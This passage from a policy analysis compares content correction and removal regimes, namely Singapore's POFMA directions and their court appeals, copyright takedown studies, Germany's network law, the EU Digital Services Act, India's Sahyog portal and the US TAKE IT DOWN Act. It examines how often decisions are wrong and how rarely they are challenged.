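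The Online Citizen, one of the most frequent recipients of correction directions, has an interest in describing them as an attack on commentary, and the government has an interest in defending them. The government offers as evidence that, of the 24 directions to the publisher it had counted by 25 March 2026, the publisher had challenged three in court, all without success, and had not disputed 20 others. The publisher may have left those directions unchallenged because it knew it was wrong, or because it decided a court case was not worth the trouble. A publisher can comply in full and still reject every statement in the notice, as The Online Citizen did that same week.

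## What notice and transparency data show about removals

Singapore publishes each correction direction, so anyone can compare the original statement with the government's reply. Removals are harder to study because the content is gone, and often only the complainant and the platform know why. Researchers have to rely on the notices that some platforms send to public archives, and on the totals that platforms publish of what they took down and who asked. These totals run to hundreds of millions, but they don't show how many removals were mistakes. Finding that out requires reading complaints alongside the material they target, which researchers have mostly done for copyright.

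### Copyright notices

Google began archiving the notices about its search engine in 2002 with a project called Chilling Effects, now Lumen. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample of the more than 108 million takedown requests archived over six months, most of them about Google's web search. The researchers and a team of graduate legal researchers reviewed the sample by hand. The requests date from 2013 and the sample numbered about 1,800, according to Copyright Evidence's catalogue entry *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*, which covers an earlier article by two of the three researchers.

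Researchers judged nearly 30% of the copyright removal requests in the sample to be of questionable validity. One request in 25 targeted material that was not the work the sender complained about, which implies about 4.5 million mismatched requests over the six months studied. Another 15% may not have identified the work or the copy clearly enough. One in 14 raised a question of fair use, the American rule that allows some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism. Some senders' software was still reporting websites that had shut down. Every request in the sample appeared to be automated.

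The 30% figure combines faults that differ greatly in seriousness. A request about a dead website removes no lawful content, and a badly described claim may still be correct. The mismatches, about 4% of the sample, are the clear mistakes. There may be others that reviewers could not detect, because a notice does not show whether the uploader had a licence. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that at least one in 25 requests was mistaken than that three in ten were.

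A second sample, from Google's image search, had worse results, with 70% of requests raising serious questions. One person had sent 53% of the requests, all of which Urban and colleagues thought were probably invalid. Roughly one in three of the remaining requests was still doubtful. The other senders were mostly individuals and small businesses, and the requests typically concerned pictures on social media, blogs and personal websites. Someone trying to remove a false post about themselves is more like these senders than like a film studio that uses software to send requests, so the image-search results may be the better guide to how a takedown system for falsehoods would work.

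A blogger on Nova Southeastern University's copyright site objected in *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* that the study by Urban and colleagues covered only notices sent to Lumen, which mostly concern Google, and so could not describe takedown requests in general. The blogger is right about the scope. Urban and colleagues also surveyed or interviewed nearly three dozen online services and notice senders, and most of the services still received few notices and had people check them. Google helped pay for the study, as the researchers disclosed, but they say neither funder saw the results before publication.

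The interviews are also the best evidence on how often uploaders file counter-notices. Only one respondent reported receiving more than a handful a year. Many reported none, including some large services that handled thousands of notices. One rights holder had sent Google nearly 9,000 notices in two years and received seven counter-notices, fewer than one per thousand. Two of the seven followed administrative errors by the rights holder, and five came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites. The researchers also found no counter-notices in the sampled requests, but this is weak evidence because the law does not require a search engine to tell anyone about a complaint, so the owners of the delisted pages may never have known.

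Uploaders who stay silent may still have a good case. One service that closes accounts after three notices said users typically did not contest the first two but became much more willing to object to the third, when they stood to lose the account. Other services said the wording of notices frightened users, who seldom knew enough copyright law to judge the risk. One described allegedly abusive ex-husbands who complained about pictures their former wives had posted, hoping a counter-notice would reveal the women's current addresses.

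The services had financial reasons to comply with notices. A court can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work, while the sender of a false notice owes only the damages the victim can prove. One service said it was "betting the company" each time it left contested material up. Most services still said they felt obliged to resist abusive notices, partly because they depend on their users' goodwill. The busiest services had little chance to do so, since some of them acted on most requests within minutes.

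Some complainants have used copyright law to suppress embarrassing or political material. In 2004 a federal court held that Diebold, a maker of voting machines, had knowingly made a false copyright claim, apparently to keep embarrassing material from the public. In October 2008 YouTube took down several of John McCain's presidential campaign commercials after copyright complaints. The waiting period before YouTube could safely restore them used up much of the remaining campaign. A complainant can also copy a critical article onto a new blog, backdate it and claim copyright in the original. AI tools make it easy to fill the blog with other plausible articles so that it looks like a real publication.

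*Who Watches the Watchmen* (2019), a later study using the same archive, is consistent with these findings but measures something slightly different. It reports that its results agree with an older study of 320 notices, in which 20% of senders had made weak copyright claims. That figure is a share of senders, whereas the 30% is a share of requests, so comparing them does not show whether accuracy changed. The paper also cites two studies, of about 500,000 and 300,000 complaints, in which a small fraction of senders, mainly copyright protection companies and trade associations, sent most of the notices.

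### Germany's network law

Germany applied a similar model to criminal speech. Its Network Enforcement Act of 2017 covered social networks with more than two million registered users in the country. After a complaint, a network had to remove manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours and most other unlawful posts within seven days, or risk fines of up to €50 million. A post was unlawful only if it broke one of the existing criminal laws listed in the Act, such as those against incitement, insult and defamation, so the Act did not cover falsehoods that broke none of them.

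Critics predicted over-removal because the Act's penalties were as one-sided as those of copyright law. Its defenders answered that the fines were for systematic failures, so a network would not be fined for getting one hard case wrong. The first half-yearly reports, published in 2018, showed that Facebook, YouTube and Twitter had each rejected most of the complaints they received, which looked like evidence against mass deletion.

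This was weak evidence, however, because the figures left out posts that a network deleted under its own house rules after an ordinary user report. A network worried about fines could therefore have tightened its house rules and deleted more lawful speech while still reporting a low removal rate under the Act. Outsiders also could not examine the deleted posts. The critics could not prove their case from the reports either, since a high removal rate might only have meant that the complaints were well founded.

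### Notices and statements of reasons in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act, or DSA, replaced most of the German law in 2024. Anyone may notify a platform of content they consider illegal. The DSA does not make falsehoods illegal, so a notice about a false statement works only if the statement breaks another law, such as one against defamation or fraud. A notice counts as making the platform aware of the content, and so potentially liable for it, only if a diligent platform could see that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. This gives platforms more room to refuse than American copyright law does. National regulators can appoint expert organisations as trusted flaggers, whose notices platforms must handle first.

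A platform that restricts a post or an account must send the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons". *Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists the required contents, which include:

- the restriction and, where relevant, the countries it covers and how long it lasts;
- the facts the platform relied on, and whether it used automated tools;
- the law or house rule in question, and why the content falls under it;
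- how the user can seek redress.

Platforms also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission runs.

A national court or authority may order a platform to act against specific illegal content, using its powers under national law. The order must explain why the content is illegal, and the platform must tell the authority what it did and tell the user how to challenge the order. Platforms do not have to send a statement of reasons for these orders, so the database is not a suitable source for them. Platforms report the number of orders in periodic transparency reports instead.

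*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers all 630 million statements that eight large social platforms sent to the database for the second half of 2025. In more than 99% of their entries, Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and TikTok were enforcing their own rules on their own initiative. Across the eight platforms, about 2.3 million entries, fewer than four in every thousand, followed a notice of illegal content from a member of the public or an organisation. Only 1,571 followed a notice from a trusted flagger. Little of this activity is recorded as a response to the law, but several platforms said they file illegal content under their own terms of service.

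Even the number of notices that led to action is uncertain, because platforms report it both in the database and in their transparency reports. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two.

| Platform | Actions after notices, in the database | Actions after notices, in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 186,213 | 155,213 |
| Instagram | 81,599 | 89,275 |
| LinkedIn | 24,570 | 484 |
| Pinterest | 335 | 1,362 |
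| Snapchat | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| TikTok | 59,412 | 95,993 |
| X | none | 388,095 |
| YouTube | 210,933 | 418,761 |

Snapchat accounts for three quarters of the database's total, yet its own report lists fewer than 3,000 such actions. X reported hundreds of thousands but entered none in the database. The database total is about twice the total from the reports, but only about half without Snapchat. Any claim about how often EU notices lead to removal therefore depends on the source.

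Other parts of the record are also unreliable. X's median delay in submitting a statement was 31 days, and TikTok's was 18. X reported making nearly all its decisions without automation, although it often made them almost instantly. More than three quarters of the entries from Facebook and Instagram concerned accounts, so an entry can't be assumed to represent a removed post.

The database contains no copies of the content, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether a decision was right. The nearest thing to an error rate comes from the platforms' own tests of their software. In an invented example, software checks a million posts, 1,000 of which break the rules, and flags 542, 520 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that broke the rules, is 96%. Its recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that it caught, is 52%. Its accuracy, the share of all posts that it classified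 correctly, is 99.95%, because most posts broke no rules and it did not flag them.

Precision, the share of flagged items that actually broke a rule, is the figure that matters for over-removal. Facebook reported 96% and YouTube 86% for ordinary users' content, so by their own measure about one flagged item in 25 on Facebook and one in seven on YouTube had broken no rule. Both companies also reported accuracy of about 99% or higher, the figure readers are most likely to notice but the least informative. These tests measure compliance with the platform's rules, so if a rule is broad enough to forbid lawful speech, the software can delete that speech without it counting as an error.

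### What governments ask for

Meta publishes a separate count of posts that it makes unavailable in one country because of that country's law. Fathima Zahra H, in *Meta’s content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh* (a lakh is 100,000), reported 27.1 million such restrictions on Facebook and Instagram worldwide in the first half of 2026. Indonesia accounted for 20.6 million and India for 5.4 million, together 96% of the total. South Korea came third with about 410,000. The worldwide figure fell slightly from the previous six months, mainly because Meta did less automated blocking in Indonesia. A country's total therefore depends heavily on how much of the blocking is automated, and a low total does not mean that its officials request few restrictions.

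Google's reports are more useful for judging removal demands because they include the requester, the stated reason and the outcome. India sent Google 4,006 requests covering 65,091 items in the first half of 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Digital Content Under Scrutiny*. Only Russia and South Korea sent more. Police made 72% of India's requests and courts made 17%. Defamation was the most common reason, cited in 2,130 requests. It is the category closest to falsehood, though a police request is only an allegation of it.

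Google removed about a third of the items, nearly all of them for breaking Indian law. It took no action on 19,402 and said it had too little information to act on another 17,473. Google therefore examined the demand and did not comply in more than half the cases. Some of the refused items may have been unlawful, and Google has a commercial interest in keeping videos up, but this is still the best available indication of what happens when a platform checks official demands before acting on them.

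Meta sometimes refuses too. Meta's *Content Restrictions Case studies* describe an August 2026 demand from Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security to restrict 100 Facebook pages and profiles linked to overseas political organisations and activists. Meta found that none of them broke its own rules. It temporarily restricted 23 in Vietnam and did not restrict the other 77, although the ministry could have restricted access to Meta's services. The same month, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator asked for restrictions on 183 accounts and pages, which included satire, political speech and reporting on regional conflicts. Meta acted on all 183, removing 92 under its own rules and blocking the other 91 in Saudi Arabia.

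The Saudi case also shows how a government's demand can be missing from the legal figures. If the company finds that a post breaks its rules, it can delete the post everywhere and record the removal as its own decision.

In a third case from that August, Vietnam's ministry wanted Threads, Meta's text-based network, to limit the spread of posts about a traffic incident in 2025. Meta kept the posts up and searchable, without a correction, but took specific topics off the list of trending subjects in Vietnam. It said this was to keep Threads available there. The change doesn't affect people who already follow the subject, but it makes others less likely to come across it. A count of removed posts would not include this intervention.

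### India's Sahyog portal

India has two legal routes to removal (Hindustan Times, *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained*, 2026). Section 69A of the Information Technology Act permits blocking orders on specified grounds. Under Section 79, a platform can lose its normal immunity for users' posts if it does not remove unlawful content after officials notify it. This second route is in effect notice-and-takedown, with a police officer or other official as the complainant. The home ministry's cybercrime centre built a portal for it called Sahyog, Hindi for "cooperation". *Cybercrime crackdown* (Ranjan, 2026) described the portal as automating the delivery of notices from authorised agencies to platforms.

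The government has changed the rules twice since 2025. From November 2025, only senior officials could send these notices, and they had to state the legal basis and the exact web address. A more senior official also had to review the notices every month. These requirements gave the government more reason to check a notice before sending it. In February 2026, a second amendment cut the time for platforms to comply from 36 hours to three, which left them very little time to check a notice. It also added duties concerning AI-made media and required platforms to block identical copies of content that officials had already flagged.

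The Indian government's removal orders then rose from about 2,300 in the year to October 2025 to nearly 200,000 between March and July 2026, according to Iyer (2026) in *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns*. Mishra (2026), in *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months*, reported a higher official figure for the same five months. Agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses, of which state authorities sent 244,000 and the cybercrime centre 51,000. Mathrubhumi repeated a newspaper's count of nearly 195,000 directions to Facebook, Instagram and YouTube alone, or one every 68 seconds. The official figure is probably higher because it covers more platforms and counts web addresses, and one direction can list several.

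At these volumes, the monthly review is unlikely to be thorough. India has 36 states and union territories, so the state figure averages more than 1,300 addresses a month for each. A senior official with other duties can look for patterns in a list that long but can hardly consider each post.

According to Iyer, Meta has reportedly connected its systems to Sahyog so that it processes orders automatically, without an employee reviewing them. The government's fact-checking unit called reports of automated blocking misleading and said Meta had requested the connection in 2025. This responds to the suggestion that the government imposed the connection, but the system could still remove posts without anyone reading them.

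Meta's restrictions in India rose from 41,400 in the second half of 2025 to 5.44 million in the first half of 2026. The company said most of them came from automated compliance requirements, with no matching rise in individual orders. The figures support this, since Meta restricted roughly 18 items on two services for every web address that officials sent to all platforms. However, the periods covered by the two counts overlap by only four months.

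Matching copies automatically is useful against an AI-made clip that hundreds of accounts repost, but it also multiplies mistakes. If an official wrongly flags a genuine recording, the software will remove every identical copy, including those posted by people the official doesn't know about. No order names those users' posts, so it is harder for them to find out whom to complain to.

Accounts differ on what officials are removing. The government says that most takedowns over the past two years concerned financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. Surya and Usmani's *Blocked, never told why* reports that the Software Freedom Law Centre (SFLC), an Indian digital rights group, analysed removals after youth-led protests and found that most were political. Both findings can be true, because the government counted all takedowns over two years while SFLC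 looked at a politically tense period. SFLC's tracker is also more likely to include censored activists than fraudsters, who have no reason to report losing a scam page. Meta lists online gambling-style games, communal hostility and AI-made depictions of public figures among the affected subjects, but does not give numbers for each.

Some of the removed material was neither fraudulent nor, on its face, false. In July 2026 Instagram made the account of the Cockroach Janta Party, a satirical youth movement, temporarily unavailable in India, and the only explanation its founder could show was a "legal request". In October Instagram restricted a video in India that had more than 11 million views and showed a woman clinging to a pole as police tried to detain her at a protest in Delhi. Singh, in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, found similar restrictions on journalists, political parties and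 media organisations.

Surya and Usmani interviewed Prashanth Rangaswamy, a film critic. X had restricted his satirical post about a regional party within hours. X told him that India's information technology ministry had requested the restriction and that he could object by email. Raman Kumar, an Instagram user who had posted a video about quotas for women from disadvantaged castes, did not learn why action was taken against it or who had requested it, and he had no way to appeal. A European user in the same situation would be entitled to know both the reason and who made the request.

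The same reporters got no answer to their request for official information about Sahyog notices, and only one Delhi police station replied to their questions. Organisations that try to fill this gap have also become targets. *Takedown requests on X against Indian accounts that document online censorship* (anoni.net community, 2026) describes two notices in the Delhi Police's name that asked X to remove or hide the accounts of two digital rights groups, one of them SFLC, and of a user who compiles blocking orders. By 8 November neither the police nor the government had confirmed that the notices were genuine. If they were forged, that would be a different weakness in a system that expects platforms to act on an official notice within three hours.

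India has also tried something closer to a correction. On 10 October the information technology ministry advised Meta to add context to images of ongoing public events and to keep its recommendations from favouring a single viewpoint. The advisory came on the day of a large protest in Delhi against the head of the election commission. Context can help people understand a misleading clip, but a ministry that asks for it on the day of a protest against an official is open to the same suspicion as one that orders removal.

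### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The American law on intimate images is narrower than any of these systems, and it explicitly covers deepfakes. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to offer a way to report intimate images shared without the subject's consent. They must remove a reported image and its copies within 48 hours, according to Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), a reprint of advice from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the requirement.

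The Act treats a stolen photograph and an AI forgery alike, because the harm to the person shown does not depend on which it is. Nobody therefore has to decide whether the image is false. A correction would do little for that person, since viewers can share an image they know is fake.

Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* requires a removal request to include a signature, enough information to find the content, a brief good-faith statement that the content was published without consent, and contact details. It does not require proof that the sender is the person in the picture, or a statement under penalty of perjury like the one a copyright complainant must make when claiming to represent the owner.

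Congress did not include a counter-notice, and the copyright version would be awkward here. A victim of image abuse would have about two weeks to hire a lawyer and sue, or see the picture return. Exchanging names and addresses would also be dangerous, since the uploader is often a former partner. Most people who post such images have no lawful interest in restoring them, so the case for delay is much weaker than for, say, a campaign commercial.

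But a completed form does not establish that a report is true. Someone could report a news photograph, a consenting performer's own work or a satirical drawing of a politician, and the platform would have 48 hours to decide whether it qualified. As with a copyright notice, the safe choice for the platform is to remove the material. The uploader can appeal if the platform has a process for it, but the Act does not require the platform to respond.

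Public information about the first months is mostly about enforcement. In May 2026 the FTC sent letters warning a dozen websites to comply. *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which the FTC published in September, directs people to a complaints site if a platform has not acted after 48 hours. These complaints will show where platforms leave abusive images up. The Act gives people no deadline to invoke when a platform wrongly removes their lawful pictures, so wrongful removals will probably remain much harder to count.

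## How often courts review these decisions, and what they decide

Counts of corrections and removals include both right and wrong decisions. One of the few ways to look for mistakes is to see how often people challenge the decisions and win. In Singapore, recipients have taken between 5% and 9% of orders to court, depending on how one counts. For copyright takedowns, the best available figure for how often uploaders object at all is below one in a thousand.

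### Counting Singapore's appeals

By June 2024, ministers had received 17 applications from recipients of POFMA directions, according to figures that two ministries gave Goh. Three recipients asked for changes because they could not comply for technical reasons, and ministers agreed each time. The other 14 asked for cancellation. Ministers granted one, to the East Asia Forum, after the author had apologised and the article had been removed, but did not admit error.

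Eight of the 13 unsuccessful applicants appealed to the High Court. The courts dismissed six appeals, one appellant withdrew, and the opposition Singapore Democratic Party won in part.

| Denominator | 14 applications to cancel | 8 appeals to the High Court |
|---|---|---|
| 113 Correction Directions, to June 2024 | 12.4% | 7.1% |
| 138 correction orders of all three kinds, to June 2024 | 10.1% | 5.8% |
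| 163 orders of every kind, to June 2024 | 8.6% | 4.9% |
| 146 Correction Directions, to July 2026, if nobody had objected since | 9.6% | 5.5% |

The share of directions that courts review is best calculated from the 113 Correction Directions, because the 163 orders include website blocks and declarations, which are different decisions with different grounds for challenge. A single application or appeal can cover several directions. The SDP's first appeal covered three, and one by the online magazine Jom covered more than one. At least ten of the 113 directions, or 9%, therefore went before a judge.

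The success rate also depends on whether one counts appeals or directions. One of eight appeals succeeded in part, or one of seven if the withdrawn appeal is excluded. The courts set aside half of one direction out of 113.

People have objected since June 2024, so the last row of the table gives a minimum. In April 2025 the SDP asked K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, to change a direction it had obeyed since June 2024. The direction attributed to the party a claim that the authorities prosecuted three women for organising support for Palestinians, which the party denied making. Singapore Law Watch's *Shanmugam rejects SDP's appeal to change Pofma directive* reported that the home affairs ministry pointed to the party's delay of more than nine months. The party had said it would go to the High Court if the minister refused.

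### A sentence about lost jobs

The SDP's partial win came from a June 2019 article on immigration policy, which mentioned "a rising proportion of Singapore PMETs getting retrenched" (professionals, managers, executives and technicians being laid off). The party linked to the article in two Facebook posts later that year, one of them a paid post with a chart that had a falling arrow for "Local PMET Employment".

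On 14 December 2019 the manpower minister had three Correction Directions issued, one for the article and one for each post. The party put up the notices, applied for cancellation on 3 January and was refused three days later. It went to court on 8 January, and the High Court heard the case the following week.

Much of the argument was about what "rising proportion" meant. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 local workers lose their jobs in one year, 50 of them PMETs, and 80 lose their jobs the next year, 48 of them PMETs. The PMETs' share of layoffs rises from 50% to 60%, although fewer PMETs are laid off. The SDP said it had meant a share of this kind. The Straits Times had run a March 2019 article headlined "PMETs make up rising share of retrenched locals". The minister took the SDP's sentence to mean that the number of PMETs losing their jobs was rising, which would be false in this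 example.

In the Singapore High Court's *Singapore Democratic Party v Attorney-General* (2020), Justice Ang Cheng Hock rejected the minister's reading because it ignored the word "proportion", and the party's because its article did not cite the newspaper or explain what the proportion was of. He adopted the government's fallback reading, that a growing share of all local PMETs were losing their jobs. If there were 10,000 PMETs in both years of the example, that share would have fallen from 0.50% to 0.48%. He found no rising trend in the real figures and upheld all three directions.

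The Court of Appeal later returned to the minister's reading and upheld the directions about this sentence as well. The party lost in both courts, although they read the sentence differently.

### The 2021 judgment

The Court of Appeal heard the SDP's case together with one from The Online Citizen. The news site had reported a claim by Lawyers for Liberty, a Malaysian group, that officers at Changi Prison kicked prisoners in the neck if the rope broke during a hanging. The site argued that it had reported the claim without vouching for it.

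In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *The Online Citizen Pte Ltd v Attorney-General* (2021), five judges considered for the first time how the Act works and whether it is constitutional. They set out five steps for a court that is reviewing a direction, which Singapore Courts summarises:

1. Work out what the minister meant by the statement that the direction calls false.
2. Decide whether the article or post makes that statement.
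3. Decide whether a reasonable person would take it as a statement of fact.
4. Decide whether it is false.
5. Check that someone in Singapore has had access to it online.

At the second step, a minister needs only one reasonable reading to be false. The Court of Appeal rejected the approach used in defamation cases, where judges choose a single correct meaning of the disputed words, because the Act is meant to deal with falsehoods quickly. It is enough if an "appreciable segment" of the audience in Singapore, or a particular class of it, would understand the words as the minister did. The author's intention does not matter, and neither does the fact that the author was repeating someone else, so The Online Citizen lost.

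The government had argued for this rule in the High Court. Its lawyers said that defamation law needed a single meaning so that juries could assess damages, but that a single-meaning rule here would protect people who wrote ambiguously to mislead some readers. Ang worried that a minister could pick out one false meaning among many true ones. The government's lawyer replied that a statement would probably have only two or three reasonable meanings. This was not very reassuring, since the minister would still need only one of them to be false.

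The rule also weakens The Online Citizen's later complaint that ministers rewrote its inferences about two soldiers as factual claims. A court would ask whether a sizeable group of readers would have taken the article to make those claims. The publisher would have to argue that hardly any would, which is harder than showing that its own reading was reasonable.

A court cannot, however, uphold a direction by finding a falsehood in the article other than the one the direction names. The SDP partly won because of this rule. The minister had taken the chart to mean that employment had fallen among citizens and permanent residents together. But the post spoke of "home-grown Singaporean talent", so the Court of Appeal found that readers would take "local" to mean citizens only. Because the post had not made the statement the minister called false, the court set aside the half of the third direction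 that concerned the chart, without finding that the chart was accurate.

The SDP's partial win, after almost 22 months of dispute, led the government to issue a new correction direction. After the High Court ruling in 2020, the Singapore Ministry of Manpower's *Statement on the High Court's Dismissal of the Singapore Democratic Party's Appeal* had said that the party "had put out falsehoods" and listed employment among the subjects on which the court had found against it.

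### Who has to prove what

The Act does not specify whether the minister must prove a statement false or the recipient must prove it true. Two High Court judges disagreed on this in early 2020. Justice Ang Cheng Hock put the burden on the minister in the SDP's case, and Justice Belinda Ang put it on the recipient in The Online Citizen's case.

Ang Cheng Hock reasoned that because the minister wanted to curtail the constitutional right to free speech, the minister should prove the facts that justified it. The court's rules also describe the appeal as a rehearing, which he took to mean that a judge should give no weight to the minister's decision. Finally, he thought it unfair to expect an individual to match the state's access to evidence.

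Ang illustrated the last point with a hypothetical claim that 10% of national servicemen suffer a serious injury during their service. A minister could issue a direction whose only stated basis was that the true figure was far lower. The regulations require the minister to give reasons, but not to supply the records behind them. Ang reasoned that if the recipient had the burden of proof, a minister could win without ever producing evidence.

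The Court of Appeal disagreed. It started from the legal presumption that officials act lawfully, so anyone who alleges otherwise must show some basis. It worried that, without this requirement, people who had made baseless claims would bring baseless appeals and force ministers to prove their case every time. Since the regulations require the minister to explain why the statement is false, it also thought the recipient should explain what is wrong with that explanation.

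But the recipient at first needs to show only a prima facie case of reasonable suspicion, meaning some initial evidence that the direction may be wrong. The minister must then produce evidence in reply, and the court decides which side is more likely to be right. In the national service example, a blogger's survey of former servicemen might be enough to make the ministry open its records. If neither side had any evidence, the blogger would win under Ang's rule but lose under the Court of Appeal's.

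This makes claims about closed institutions the hardest to defend. Lawyers for Liberty relied on an unnamed prison officer, and The Online Citizen had no evidence of its own. The claim may well have been baseless, as the court found, but a publisher with a true story from a similar source would also struggle to defend it.

The meaning of the words mattered more in the SDP's case than the burden of proof, which did not decide the outcome. The party lost completely when the minister had the burden and won in part when it had the burden itself. Both sides also had published government employment statistics to argue about.

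### Whether a correction restricts speech

The government argued that the constitution does not protect false statements, so a direction against one cannot infringe anybody's rights. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because a statement keeps its constitutional protection until a court finds it false, even if a minister believes it is false.

The court then held that a Correction Direction does not restrict free speech. Authors can leave the statement up, edit it and go on arguing for it, provided they also display the notice. The Online Citizen argued that the right to speak includes a right not to speak, and that the notice forced it to defame itself by announcing its own error. The court answered that the site could tell readers it was challenging the direction.

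This conclusion depends on the statement staying up, so it would be hard to extend to a Stop Communication Direction, which makes the author withdraw the statement. To defend such a direction, the government would have to rely on the court's second line of reasoning, that Parliament may restrict speech to protect public order, which falsehoods can endanger by undermining trust in the government or elections.

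Ang had described the same notice as a curtailment of free speech. The disagreement is partly about whether to judge a direction by its terms or by its results. An author who puts up the notice loses little, but a foreign news site that refuses can lose its whole readership in Singapore, as the East Asia Forum and MalaysiaNow did.

### Appeals since the 2021 judgment

The SDP's second appeal arose from the 2020 election. In 2018 the head of Singapore's housing board had said in a lecture that living density would rise from 11,000 to 13,700 people per square kilometre by 2030. A newspaper reader multiplied 13,700 by Singapore's 720 square kilometres and got 9.86 million people. The board replied in the same newspaper that this calculation was wrong because living density counts only land available for urban areas, which excludes ports, airports and military land.

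On 3 July 2020, a week before polling day, the SDP repeated the claim on Facebook. It wrote "population density" where the lecture had said "living density", and linked to the reader's letter. The party received a Correction Direction the next day.

In *Singapore Democratic Party v Attorney-General* (2022), an appeal to the Singapore High Court, Justice Woo Bih Li inferred that the party had known of the board's reply and changed the wording deliberately. He also checked the method against the density in 2018. Multiplying 11,000 people per square kilometre by 720 square kilometres gives 7.92 million people, but the actual population was below 6.9 million. This is the strongest evidence that a court independently checked a minister's decision, because anyone can repeat the calculation.

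The party waited 44 days before applying for cancellation and filed its appeal on the last of the 14 days allowed. The court held a first hearing nine days later, then adjourned the case until the Singapore Court of Appeal had ruled on the Act. Woo dismissed the appeal on 10 May 2022, 675 days after the direction. That July, the Court of Appeal refused permission for a further appeal without an oral hearing (*Singapore Democratic Party v Attorney-General*, 2022).

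The party had also asked for an open court hearing. Woo refused because judges normally hear this type of application in private unless there is a special reason not to. The courts published their judgments, but the public could not watch the government defend the direction.

The court decided Jom's appeals faster. On 7 July 2023, Jom published an article about the Ridout Road affair and about whether Instagram had accepted a request for censorship. The first direction came on 16 July (Singapore High Court, 2023), and the dispute was about whether the article had made the statements at all. The court dismissed the appeals on 6 September, 52 days after the first direction. Gutzy Asia's *High Court dismisses Jom's appeals against correction directions* (2023) reports that the judge gave the two sides ten days to write in about costs if they could not agree. A losing appellant normally doesn't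 have to pay the government's costs, but that rule applies to individuals, and Jom's publisher is a company.

### How often people challenge removals

Copyright takedowns have no exact equivalent of these figures. Counter-notices go to the platform rather than to a court, so they are most comparable to the 14 applications to Singapore's ministers, or about 12 for every 100 Correction Directions. The rights holder that told Urban and colleagues about nearly 9,000 notices to Google had received seven counter-notices, or 0.08%. That is one company's experience, but most of the services in the same study also received few or none, and court cases must be rarer still.

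For intimate images, Congress left out the counter-notice altogether, so the comparable rate under the TAKE IT DOWN Act is zero by design.

The EU has made objecting much easier. Under the Digital Services Act, users can complain to the platform for free for at least six months after a decision, and the platform may not rely only on software to decide the complaint. Users file millions of these complaints, and platforms often reverse their decisions. The reversals show that platforms make many mistakes, but these complaints do not count towards the review rate because the company is reviewing its own decisions.

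A user can then take the dispute to a certified outside body, usually for free, although the platform does not have to accept the result. These bodies handle thousands of cases, a tiny fraction of all decisions. Eight platforms filed 630 million statements of reasons for the second half of 2025, so 10,000 disputes over that period would be one for every 63,000 statements. The true rate for posts would be higher, because many of those statements concern whole accounts, but it would still be far below Singapore's.

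These EU routes cover the platform's own decisions. If a national authority ordered the removal, the user has to challenge the authority in that country's courts. In India, even going to court is often impractical. Raman Kumar, whose Instagram video about quotas for women was restricted, never learned who had requested the restriction, so he did not know whom to sue.

### When courts rule on the power itself

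A single ruling on a law can matter more than any number of appeals against individual orders. In India, courts have gone both ways.

In 2023 the Indian government changed its internet rules to let an official fact-check unit identify false or misleading information about the central government's business. Platforms that kept up posts the unit flagged risked losing their legal immunity. The Bombay High Court struck the change down in 2024, before the unit had started work. The government's older fact-checking unit still publishes denials, but platforms can ignore them without risking their immunity.

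In September 2025, the Karnataka High Court dismissed X's case against Sahyog, the portal through which officials send removal notices. X had argued that the government was using the portal to order removals without the safeguards in India's blocking law. The court held, among other things, that X could not rely on the constitutional right to free speech, because only Indian citizens have that right. X said it would appeal. Within two months, the government tightened the rules on who could send the notices.

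Together, these rulings deny the government a power like Singapore's but leave it one that is easier to use out of public view. Officials can't make platforms act on a finding that a claim about the government is false, but they can ask platforms to remove the same post as unlawful, for example as defamation. Under the Karnataka ruling, X cannot raise a free speech objection to the notices it receives, and the users who can may never see them.

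Mongolia's Constitutional Court struck down a criminal offence of spreading false information in November 2025. The offence punished speakers rather than requiring corrections or removals, but Abbas and colleagues group the case with the Bombay ruling. In both, the judges were concerned about vague wording and weak safeguards on the state's power to decide what is true. Abbas and colleagues caution that two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

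Singapore's law gives ministers a similar power and survived in court. Its remedy is milder and recipients can reach a judge quickly, but the constitutions also differ. Singapore's allows restrictions on speech that Parliament considers "necessary or expedient" for listed purposes, whereas India's requires restrictions to be reasonable, and judges decide for themselves whether they are. A correction law copied from Singapore could therefore fail elsewhere, even if a minister used it in the same way.

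### Why so few people go to court

Few people challenge orders, perhaps because the orders are right or because a challenge is not worth the trouble. Singapore's court record gives some support to the first explanation. Ang found against the SDP even with the burden of proof on the minister, and simple arithmetic disproved the population claim. Ministers also choose which statements to correct, so they can avoid doubtful cases.

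Judges have examined only about a tenth of the directions issued by June 2024, and for most of those they asked only whether one reasonable reading of the statement was false. The minister decides whether a correction is in the public interest, so a publisher can't win an appeal by arguing that ministers correct critics and ignore supporters.

Legal costs are probably not the main obstacle to challenging a direction. Eight of the 13 unsuccessful applicants went on to court, so the expense did not deter most of them. Applying to the minister does not require a lawyer, yet ministers received only 14 applications for cancellation in a period with 113 Correction Directions. Some applications covered more than one direction, as the SDP's first did, but most directions probably went unchallenged. Some recipients must have accepted that they were wrong. Others may have seen little point in asking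 the minister who had just called their statement false, and the fact that only one application succeeded suggests they were right.

Delay matters most in an election. The SDP's notice about population went up five days before polling day. The fastest court procedure takes about nine days, so the party could not have had a ruling in time. A party in that position has little to gain from suing, even if it is right.

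Complying with a correction order is also easy. The Online Citizen can attach its own rebuttal to the official notice on the same day, and its readers see both. Many publishers would reasonably prefer that to a court case, so a low review rate is less worrying for corrections than for removals.

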